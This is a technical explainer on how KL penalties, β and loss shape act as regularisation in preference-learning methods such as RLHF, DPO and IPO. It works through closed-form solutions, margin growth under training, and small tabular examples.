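# Regularisation in preference-learning objectives and its effect on learned preferences

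## What is a regularised preference-learning objective?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements that compare two of its answers or rate a single one. Developers first train the model to predict text across a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference learning is the last stage, and developers use it partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

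The objective is the quantity that this training maximises or minimises. An objective is regularised when part of it keeps the model near its starting point. The strength and form of the regularisation help determine which answers the model ends up favouring.

### Feedback, rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. In the example, a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources because political positions change. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer.

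An item of pairwise feedback consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The pair alone doesn't show whether the judge cared about, for example, a correct name or a careful caveat. Graded feedback instead scores each response separately, such as 90 out of 100 for one and 15 for the other.

The policy, π, is the probability distribution the model defines over responses to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every string the model could produce, including "Jacob Zuma". The reference policy, πref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The reward r(y) is a number that measures how good response y is. We observe choices between responses rather than the rewards themselves, so we have to assume how the two are related.

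The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and certainty would need an infinite gap. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, but they do have a natural unit, because a gap of 1 always means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

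The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent all preferences. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact condition. Rewards that reproduce the preferences exist if and only if, for any three options A, B and C, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. When this condition fails, a bigger network does not help, because no rewards fit the preferences.

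### The objective and its solution

Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons, by choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy. For one prompt, the second stage has this objective:

maximise over π: E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ πref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy πref, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that are unlikely under πref. The coefficient β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to πref.

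The formula predates its use in chatbots. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied it to sequence-generating models, dividing the reward by a constant c, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined the penalty with a reward model fitted to human choices among four candidate texts. It either kept β constant or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence.

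Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response. This would happen even with a flawless reward. A learned reward adds the danger of overoptimisation, where the policy drifts to responses on which the reward model is wrong.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives it line by line. Divide the objective by β, which does not move its maximum, and collect everything under one logarithm:

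−E[log(π(y) / (πref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))]

This looks like a negative KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one. So let Z be its sum over all responses and define

πopt(y) = πref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective, still divided by β, becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ πopt). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective has a unique maximum at π = πopt. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for πopt as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence that updates it.

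If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference gives each a probability of one third, then at β = 1 their weights are e², e and 1, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

| β | Response with reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
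| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.003 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 1. At β = 10 the policy is almost the same as the reference. At β = 0.1 it is almost deterministic, and its divergence from the reference is 1.10, which is about the maximum possible (log 3) when the reference is uniform over three responses.

With a uniform reference, the ranking of the responses is the same at every β, but with a non-uniform reference it can depend on β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a pair of responses, the log-odds under the optimal policy equal the log-odds under the reference plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose people prefer a response with reward 2 to one with reward 1, but the reference makes the reward-1 response ten times as likely. At β = 1, the reward gap multiplies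 the odds in favour of the better response by only 2.7, so the optimal policy still produces the response people like less 3.7 times as often as the one they prefer. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which makes the better response about 2,200 times as likely as the worse one.

Korbak and colleagues describe β as the amount of reward needed to justify a given departure from the reference. The optimal policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model sets that scale and makes β = 1 a natural point of comparison. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy produces two responses in the same ratio as people choose between them, which is 73 to 27 when their rewards differ by 1. A smaller β makes the policy favour the preferred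 response more strongly than people do, and a larger β makes it favour that response less strongly.

### From the solution to DPO

Computing πopt directly is hopeless for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this by running the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

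r(y) = β log(πopt(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z

So a policy and its reference together determine a reward function, up to a constant. In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the optimal policy to the reference are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are the original rewards 2, 1 and 0, each lowered by log Z = 1.31.

The constant is still unknown, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z, and subtraction removes it:

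probability that A beats B = σ(β × [log(πopt(A)/πref(A)) − log(πopt(B)/πref(B))])

The quantity in square brackets is the margin: how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of A than that of B, relative to the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the trainable policy in place of πopt, takes A to be the preferred response and B the rejected one, and minimises

−log σ(β × margin)

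averaged over the dataset. The reward model and the reinforcement learning both disappear, leaving an ordinary classification problem on a fixed set of pairs. The cancellation depends on having a pair. A lone graded response has nothing to subtract, and log Z stays.

β now sits inside the logistic function, where it no longer looks like the price of anything. Its effect shows in where the loss stops falling. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the average loss over many judgements is lowest when β × margin equals the log-odds of p. For a 73% preference the log-odds are 1, so the margin settles at 0.1 when β = 10, at 1 when β = 1 and at 10 when β = 0.1. β is the exchange rate between the strength of a preference and the distance the policy moves for it. In their sentiment experiment Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5, which covers a hundredfold range of that distance.

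In each gradient step, a pair pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with weight β σ(−β × margin). The weight is β/2 at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

Wills and colleagues stress that DPO compares ratios to the reference rather than raw probabilities, so a policy can have a positive margin on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. The margin can also be positive when both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Lambert shows this in a training run of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

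### When DPO and two-stage training agree

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO agrees with RLHF even without this assumption. Every reward function has an optimal policy, and the reward function's Bradley-Terry loss equals that policy's DPO loss. Every policy is also optimal for some reward function. The minimum of one loss therefore corresponds to the minimum of the other, so both methods arrive at the same policy even when no reward function fits the preferences exactly.

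The argument does have conditions:

- Both methods learn from the same comparisons, with the same reference and the same β, and both reach the exact minimum.
- That minimum exists at finite rewards. A response that wins every comparison breaks this, since its best-fitting reward is infinite.
- The policy can take the form that the solution calls for.

The last condition is doubtful for real models. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the derivation of DPO assumes that the policy class contains every possible distribution over responses, and that without this assumption the equivalence can fail even with unlimited clean data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the equivalence for restricted models, provided that the reward model and the policy cover the same set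 of reward functions and that the policy can represent the unrestricted optimum.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO when either the reward model or the policy, but not both, is too limited to express its target. It measures performance by the regularised objective, computed with the true reward. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

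Limited data can add a separate gap even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to few features achieves an error of roughly k log d / n. The difference is large if, for example, only ten features out of ten thousand matter.

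Yang and colleagues make a stronger objection. They argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only when the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, and that otherwise DPO only seeks to improve on the reference. This does happen, as with the tilted reference in the example above. But by their own formula, the RLHF optimum also ranks the worse response higher in exactly the same cases, so it is hard to see how this could distinguish the two methods. They also argue that a badly tilted reference gives DPO too little gradient, but the weight on a pair depends on the margin, which is zero at the start of training for any reference. A poor reference combined with a large β seems better described as a problem for both methods.

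### Penalties, loss shapes and side effects

"Regularisation" covers three things in this literature. The simplest is an explicit penalty, such as the β KL term in RLHF. The training program estimates this term on responses that the current policy has just produced, so the penalty continues to apply as the policy changes. DPO has no such term. Only its derivation connects it to the penalty, by guaranteeing that the minimiser of the loss also solves the penalised problem when the conditions above hold. Lambert notes that, as a result, the data and β fix in advance how far DPO ends up from the reference, whereas some reinforcement-learning runs adjust the penalty during training.

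The shape of the loss can also affect whether a policy is held back. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if every label for a pair favours the same response, no finite margin minimises the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "unbounded preference pushing". Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues propose, instead uses a squared loss with a finite target, so the loss rises again if the margin overshoots the target.

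Training can also regularise as a side effect. The classic example is logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) describes how gradient descent then makes the parameters grow without limit, while their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest gap. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to DPO, using a linear approximation that is valid near the starting parameters. Where no finite minimum exists, the resulting policy depends on when training stopped. Two runs with the same loss, data and β can end at different distances from the reference, and the shorter run is in effect more strongly regularised.

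Two-stage training can also regularise the policy as a side effect. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is robust partly because its reward models underfit. The ideal reward for a response that always wins is infinite, but the fitted reward is finite, which keeps the policy closer to its reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a given KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, the penalty yields more of the learned reward but no more of the true reward. Because of results like these, it is risky to assume that β causes everything that happens when a developer changes it in a large training run.

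### Tabular settings

Researchers can separate these influences more easily in a tabular setting, a small problem in which each response has its own freely adjustable score. Azar and colleagues use one with three responses. The policy is a vector of three scores, which a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) turns into probabilities. Raising one score changes the other responses' probabilities only because probabilities must sum to one. They train the policy for 18,000 steps with a standard optimiser and repeat each run with ten random seeds.

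Simulated preferences are useful because the experimenter specifies them and can often compute the population optimum, the solution that unlimited data and perfect optimisation would reach. In one experiment, the simulated judges are indifferent among 1,000 responses. The correct policy is therefore uniform, and any departure from it must come from the limited sample or the training procedure, rather than from an unknown human taste or a network too small to express the answer. Each run also takes little computing, so a researcher can vary β, the loss or the number of comparisons one at a time.

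Small problems of this kind also satisfy the assumption that Gopalan and colleagues find in the derivation of DPO, so if DPO goes wrong on them, a network's limited capacity cannot be the cause. Language models do not satisfy this assumption. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and a model computes all their probabilities from the same few billion parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of many others.

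## Why can DPO ignore its reference model, and what does IPO change?

DPO's margin settles at the log-odds of the preference divided by β. If one response always wins, the log-odds are infinite, so the margin is infinite however large β is. The optimal policy then never produces the losing response. Azar and colleagues base their critique of DPO on this and designed IPO to avoid it.

### Certain preferences and single labels

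Suppose the reference model makes A and B equally likely, and β = 10, a strong penalty. If people choose A over B 99% of the time, the optimal policy produces A 61% of the time. If they choose A 99.99% of the time, it produces A 72% of the time. If they always choose A, it produces A 100% of the time. The penalty gradually weakens as the preference approaches certainty, and has no effect once the preference is certain.

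This problem can arise even when people disagree, because DPO trains on recorded labels, and a few labels can easily agree by chance. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for response A over response B. If only one person labels the pair, A wins either all or none of the recorded comparisons. That label has a one in five chance of favouring B, in which case the optimal policy never produces A, even though most people prefer it. The chance that all the labels agree is still 52% with three labels and 11% with ten.

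Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect a typical preference dataset to have one label per pair, or at most a few. They prove that if each response has its own score and appears in only one pair, then for any β, every minimiser of the DPO loss gives all the rejected responses zero probability. They say β can only slow the approach to such a solution.

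### One objective for both methods

Azar and colleagues treat RLHF, DPO and IPO as members of one family. Let μ be the comparison distribution, which supplies the responses that people compare, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases. For one prompt, the general objective is

maximise over π: E[Ψ(probability that y beats y′)] − β KL(π ‖ πref)

where y comes from π and y′ comes from μ. (They write τ for β.) This is the RLHF objective with a particular reward, namely

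g(y) = the average of Ψ(probability that y beats y′) over y′ from μ

The exact solution from RLHF therefore also applies here. The optimal policy is proportional to πref(y) e^(g(y)/β), and the margin between two responses is (g(y) − g(y′))/β.

Now let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect the optimal policy. So with this Ψ, the objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

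Log-odds give more weight to an improvement when a response is already almost certain to win. Raising its chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The objective therefore rewards a gain of 0.9 percentage points near certainty almost six times as much as a gain of ten points in the middle. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so the reward for a near-certain win can outweigh any fixed penalty.

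IPO uses the identity function instead, Ψ(q) = q. Then g(y) is the average win rate w(y), the probability that y beats a random response from μ. This lies between 0 and 1, so the margin between two responses cannot exceed 1/β. At β = 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, even if one of them always wins. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, because every response has an average win rate even when no set of rewards fits the preferences.

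### Deriving the IPO loss

A developer could estimate the average win rates and then maximise this objective with reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on labelled pairs, as DPO's does. They start from the fact that at the optimum every pair satisfies

margin(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β

One way to reach the optimum is to minimise the average squared error in this equation, with y and y′ drawn independently from μ. In a tabular setting, this loss is quadratic in the scores and has a single minimum if μ covers the same responses as the reference.

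The dataset doesn't contain w(y), however. It contains only a label I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. Azar and colleagues show that training can use the label instead:

E[(margin(y, y′) − I/β)²]

This step is surprising because, for a given pair, the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, which usually differs from w(y) − w(y′). The two losses still have the same minimum because these differences cancel when averaged over pairs. With s(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)), the margin is s(y) − s(y′). If we expand both squares, the only policy-dependent terms that could differ are the averages of margin × I and of margin × (w(y) − w(y′)).

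- For the label, s(y) × I averages to s(y)w(y). Since y′ wins whenever I = 0, s(y′) × I averages to s(y′)(1 − w(y′)). Both responses come from μ, so the difference is the average of s(y)(2w(y) − 1).
- For the win rates, multiplying out gives twice the average of s(y)w(y), minus twice the average of s(y) times the average of w(y). The average win rate over μ is ½, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The result is again the average of s(y)(2w(y) − 1).

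The last step is to use each comparison in both orders. With the preferred response first, the target for the margin is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. If m is the margin of the preferred response over the rejected one, the average of (m − 1/β)² and m² equals (m − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. So the IPO loss for one labelled pair is

(margin − 1/(2β))²

The finite target for the margin is therefore 1/(2β).

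### Two and three responses

The simplest case has two responses, A and B, with a uniform reference and a uniform μ, and A always beats B. Half of A's comparisons are against B and half are against another copy of A, which it beats half the time, so A's average win rate is ¾ and B's is ¼. The IPO margin is the difference between these win rates divided by β, which is 1/(2β), so the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(1/(2β)). The DPO optimum produces A with probability 1 at every β.

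Suppose the data contain one comparison of each pair among three responses: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The IPO loss has a target margin of 1/(2β) for every pair, but all three margins cannot equal 1/(2β) because the margin of a over c must be the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the margins are 1/(3β) for a over b and b over c, and 2/(3β) for a over c. The average win rates (5/6, 1/2 and 1/6) give the same margins.

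| β | IPO, two responses: A | IPO, three responses: a, b, c | DPO, three responses: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.001 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 1, 0, 0 |

Azar and colleagues ran their 18,000-step experiment on this three-response problem. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01, and drew nine comparisons at random from the dataset for each step. The results hardly varied between seeds. DPO converged to always producing response a at every β they tried, and IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large.

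A response that never wins causes the opposite problem, because DPO's optimum gives it zero probability. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once and lose. However, they seem to misdescribe their experiment on this case. Both the conference version and the November 2023 preprint give the dataset as two comparisons, a over b and b over a. Neither loss then depends on the score of the third response, c, and the two comparisons cancel, so both methods should stay at the uniform reference. Those data cannot produce the reported result, in which DPO drives a probability to zero at every β. They may have meant a over b and c over b, which would leave a and c uncompared, as the text says. On that dataset, DPO's optimum would give b a probability of zero at every β, while IPO would give it 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1.

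Their experiment used 1,000 responses, indifferent judges and only 1,000 random comparisons. By chance, about 230 responses should lose every comparison they appear in, and about as many should win every one. DPO ended far from the correct uniform policy at every β. IPO came close to it when β was large but also failed when β was small. In a version with 100 responses, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, but IPO needed far fewer. This is good evidence that β controls IPO better than it controls DPO. It is weaker evidence that IPO learns better policies, because the reference policy was already correct, so any method that stayed close to it would do well.

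IPO is also more conservative than DPO at the same β, even when the labels are not unanimous. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and there are unlimited labels. The DPO margin is 1.39/β, but the IPO margin is only 0.3/β. At β = 1, with a uniform reference, DPO produces A 80% of the time and IPO produces it 57% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to tune β separately for each method.

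IPO's advantage is clearer with a single label. The label gives a margin of 0.5/β with probability 80% and −0.5/β with probability 20%. The average is 0.3/β, the same margin that unlimited labels would give. Individual errors remain, but they are bounded and average to zero, whereas DPO's errors are infinite in both directions.

Fisch and colleagues point out that, under IPO's squared loss, adding evidence that one response is better than another can shrink the margin between them. Suppose the data show only that a beats b and b beats c. IPO can then meet both targets exactly, and the margin of a over c is 1/β. If we add a comparison in which a beats c, that margin shrinks to 2/(3β). However, IPO's derivation assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from μ, and the two-comparison dataset violates this because it leaves out a pair. With the full set, IPO gives the solution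 that its objective defines. But real datasets leave out most pairs, so the size of an IPO margin can depend on which comparisons the dataset includes.

### How quickly the DPO margin grows

DPO would reach an infinite margin only after infinite training. For a single pair, we can work out how far it gets before then. Suppose that A and B have their own scores, that training starts at the reference, and that the only label favours A. Each step of plain gradient descent raises A's score by the step size times βσ(−βm), where m is the margin, and lowers B's score by the same amount. If t is the step size times the number of steps, and the steps are small, the margin grows at the rate

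dm/dt = 2βσ(−βm) = 2β/(1 + e^(βm))

Multiplying both sides by β(1 + e^(βm)) and integrating from m = 0 gives

βm + e^(βm) − 1 = 2β²t

Early in training, the left side is about 2βm, so m is about βt and a larger β makes the policy move faster. Later the exponential dominates, and the margin is approximately

m ≈ log(2β²t)/β

So the margin grows without limit, but only like log(β²t)/β. Each increase of 1/β in the margin multiplies the total training required by about 2.7. With a uniform reference, the probability of A is as follows.

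| Training time t | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | about 1 | 0.99995 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 10, the policy would need a t of about 4.5 × 10^17 to produce A 99% of the time. The claim that β makes no difference is therefore true of the optimum but not of training runs that stop early, at least when β is large. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. With their learning rate and number of steps, a policy trained on this pair by plain gradient descent would produce A only 74% of the time at β = 10. They used Adam, which probably made β look less important than plain gradient descent would have, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient and keeps taking sizeable steps as the gradient shrinks.

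Kruzhilov (2026) reaches a similar formula in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient βσ(−βm) falls below a small tolerance ε. The final margin is then log(β/ε − 1)/β. If β is less than 2ε, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the policy barely moves. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6ε and shrinks as β increases further.

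Kruzhilov found this pattern in a language model, Qwen3-4B, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on a public preference dataset. The KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the policy stayed close to its reference when β was very small. These values are well below the range of 0.05 to 5 that Rafailov and colleagues tried. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, Kruzhilov found that lowering β made the policy move less only when β was very small. So in ordinary use, a larger β should still keep the policy closer to its reference.

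It is also hard to tell from the DPO loss how far a policy has moved, because the loss depends only on β × margin. Kruzhilov compared two runs, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their loss curves were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on a standard test of instruction-following differed by about 14 percentage points.

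In a language model, many pairs share the same parameters, so the one-pair formula is only a rough guide. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* measures how much each pair contributes to training. In GPT-2, a small early language model, the top tenth of 1,000 pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at the start and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data. We would expect this if most pairs had reached large margins and stopped having much effect. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the contributions became concentrated within three passes, which suggests that large models can reach the slow phase of growth in a training run of normal length.

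### Does an underfitted reward model protect RLHF?

A reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, so in principle two-stage RLHF has the same problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, a fully fitted reward model rates it infinitely higher than the first response, and the policy converges to a response whose true reward is 0.

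Azar and colleagues argue that underfitting the reward model prevents this in practice. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the argument, but it shares several authors with the IPO paper, so it is not independent support. Neither team tests the explanation by training a reward model to different degrees of fit. It is plausible, though, because Zhu and colleagues describe earlier findings that a reward model's error on new comparisons can rise after a single pass through the data. This gives developers a reason to stop training early, which keeps the rewards finite.

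The one-pair calculation can measure this protection. When a reward gap is fitted to a single label, it follows the same equation as before, but without β, and reaches 5.3 at t = 100. If the reinforcement-learning stage then finds its exact optimum, the policy's margin is 5.3/β. The table compares this margin with that of DPO trained for the same time.

| β | Margin from two-stage RLHF | Margin from DPO |
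|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

With an underfitted reward model, β works as intended, and making it ten times larger makes the margin ten times smaller. But the policy doesn't always stay closer to the reference than it does with DPO. At β = 1 the two methods end equally far from the reference, and at β = 0.1 DPO moves much less. In this small case, the protection comes from stopping before the labels are fully fitted, and DPO can also get some of it by stopping early.

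A separate reward model could still help in other ways, for instance by generalising better across prompts. Fisch and colleagues tested a method that trains a reward model but doesn't use reinforcement learning. Instead, it uses a squared loss to make β × margin match the difference between the reward model's outputs for two responses. Because those outputs are finite, the target margins are finite too. IPO amounts to the special case in which every preferred response has a reward ½ higher than the rejected one.

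The summarisation experiments used training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Training a policy to match a single learned reward model beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most 50% or more than 60% of the time. On a helpfulness dataset with no artificial bias, the advantage disappeared. The policy trained this way and the best DPO policy each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties. If infinite optimal margins did serious damage in ordinary DPO training, we would expect the method with finite targets to have won more often.

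## How does the shape of the loss set the strength of regularisation?

DPO and IPO compute the same margin for each labelled pair and differ only in the function they apply to it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, turn this into a recipe. Fitting a reward model is a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one the judge preferred. Statisticians have many losses for classification, and each can serve as a function f of the reward gap between winner and loser. Replace the reward gap with β × margin, and f becomes a method for training the policy directly:

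minimise over π: the average of f(β × margin) over the dataset

The argument that linked DPO to RLHF also applies here. The policy that minimises this loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward function that minimises the reward-model loss with the same f. Changing f therefore changes the rewards that the KL penalty counteracts, but not the penalty in the derivation.

### Six losses

In the table below, z is β × margin. The last three columns give the z that minimises the average loss on a single pair when 60%, 80% or all of the labels favour the same response.

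| Loss | Method | f(z) | f″(0)/\|f′(0)\| | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/2 | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Squared | IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hinge | SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | none in 2024 | e^(−z) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Truncated quadratic | none in 2024 | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
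| Savage | none in 2024 | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 1/2 | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |

The original SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) method also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. SLiC's hinge loss ignores the strength of a preference, so a 51% majority leads to the same margin as a 99% majority. The z that minimises the exponential loss is exactly half the z that minimises the logistic loss, so the exponential loss at a given β has the same optimum as DPO at 2β. The Savage loss has the same optimum as DPO because it is the squared error of σ(z) as a prediction of the label.

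Tang and colleagues describe the family as convex, meaning that the curve never bends downwards. The Savage loss does bend downwards when z is below about −0.69, but convexity seems dispensable. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) widens the family to quasi-convex functions, which may bend either way as long as they have a single valley. The condition that f′(0) is negative matters more, because training starts at z = 0 and the loss has to increase the margin from there.

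### Converting β near the reference

While the margins are small, a Taylor expansion splits any smooth f into the same parts:

average loss ≈ f(0) − |f′(0)| β × (average margin) + ½ f″(0) β² × (average squared margin)

The term in the average margin rewards the policy for raising preferred responses over rejected ones, and the term in the squared margin penalises departures from the reference in either direction. Relative to the preference term, the penalty is proportional to β × f″(0)/|f′(0)|. A squared loss has exactly this linear-plus-quadratic form at every margin, so near the reference each smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|.

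For the logistic loss, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1/2. For (z − 1)², the derivatives are −2 and 2, so the ratio is 1. DPO at β therefore behaves like Tang and colleagues' squared loss at β/2.

This match is easy to misapply because Tang and colleagues parametrise IPO differently from Azar and colleagues, who introduced it. Tang's loss, (z − 1)², has a target margin of 1/β, whereas Azar's has a target margin of 1/(2β). Near the reference, DPO at β behaves like Tang's IPO at β/2, which has a target margin of 2/β. Azar's IPO has that same target at β/4. **DPO at β therefore behaves like Azar's IPO at β/4 near the reference**, so DPO at 0.4 corresponds to IPO at 0.1.

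The conversion works well for weak preferences but fails for strong ones. At the same β, the DPO margin is 4.05 times the original IPO margin for a 60% preference, 4.6 times for an 80% preference and 9.4 times for a 99% preference, and no conversion exists for a unanimous preference.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives another version of the IPO loss, (z − 1/2)², which has the same minimum as the original but β² times the gradient. At β = 0.1, plain gradient descent would start a hundred times more slowly with this version. Two developers who both report "IPO with β = 0.1" can therefore be training towards different targets, or towards the same target at very different speeds.

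*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's uniform target amplifies the training signal on pairs where the true reward gap is below 1/2 and dampens it on the rest. This conclusion comes from comparing IPO's target for one label with DPO's target for unlimited labels. When both targets are for unlimited labels, IPO dampens the signal on all pairs, and most on those with the strongest preferences.

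### Which losses stop pushing

Far from the reference, the strength of regularisation depends on the slope of the loss at large positive z. When all labels agree, the squared loss pushes the margin back down once z passes 1. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat beyond that point, so they stop pushing the margin up but don't push it back down. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling, so they continue to push the margin up, but more weakly as z grows.

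Tang and colleagues repeated Azar and colleagues' three-response experiment with all six losses. At β = 1, policies trained with the exponential and Savage losses converged to always producing the best response, as with DPO, while those trained with the hinge and truncated quadratic losses stayed closer to the uniform reference, as with IPO.

The losses that keep increasing the margin without limit do so at different speeds. Repeating the one-pair calculation for the exponential loss gives a margin of log(1 + 2β²t)/β, which is almost the same as DPO's late in training. The Savage margin grows about half as fast, because its gradient shrinks like e^(−2z) rather than e^(−z). With β = 1 and t = 10,000, it reaches 5.6, compared with 9.9 for DPO.

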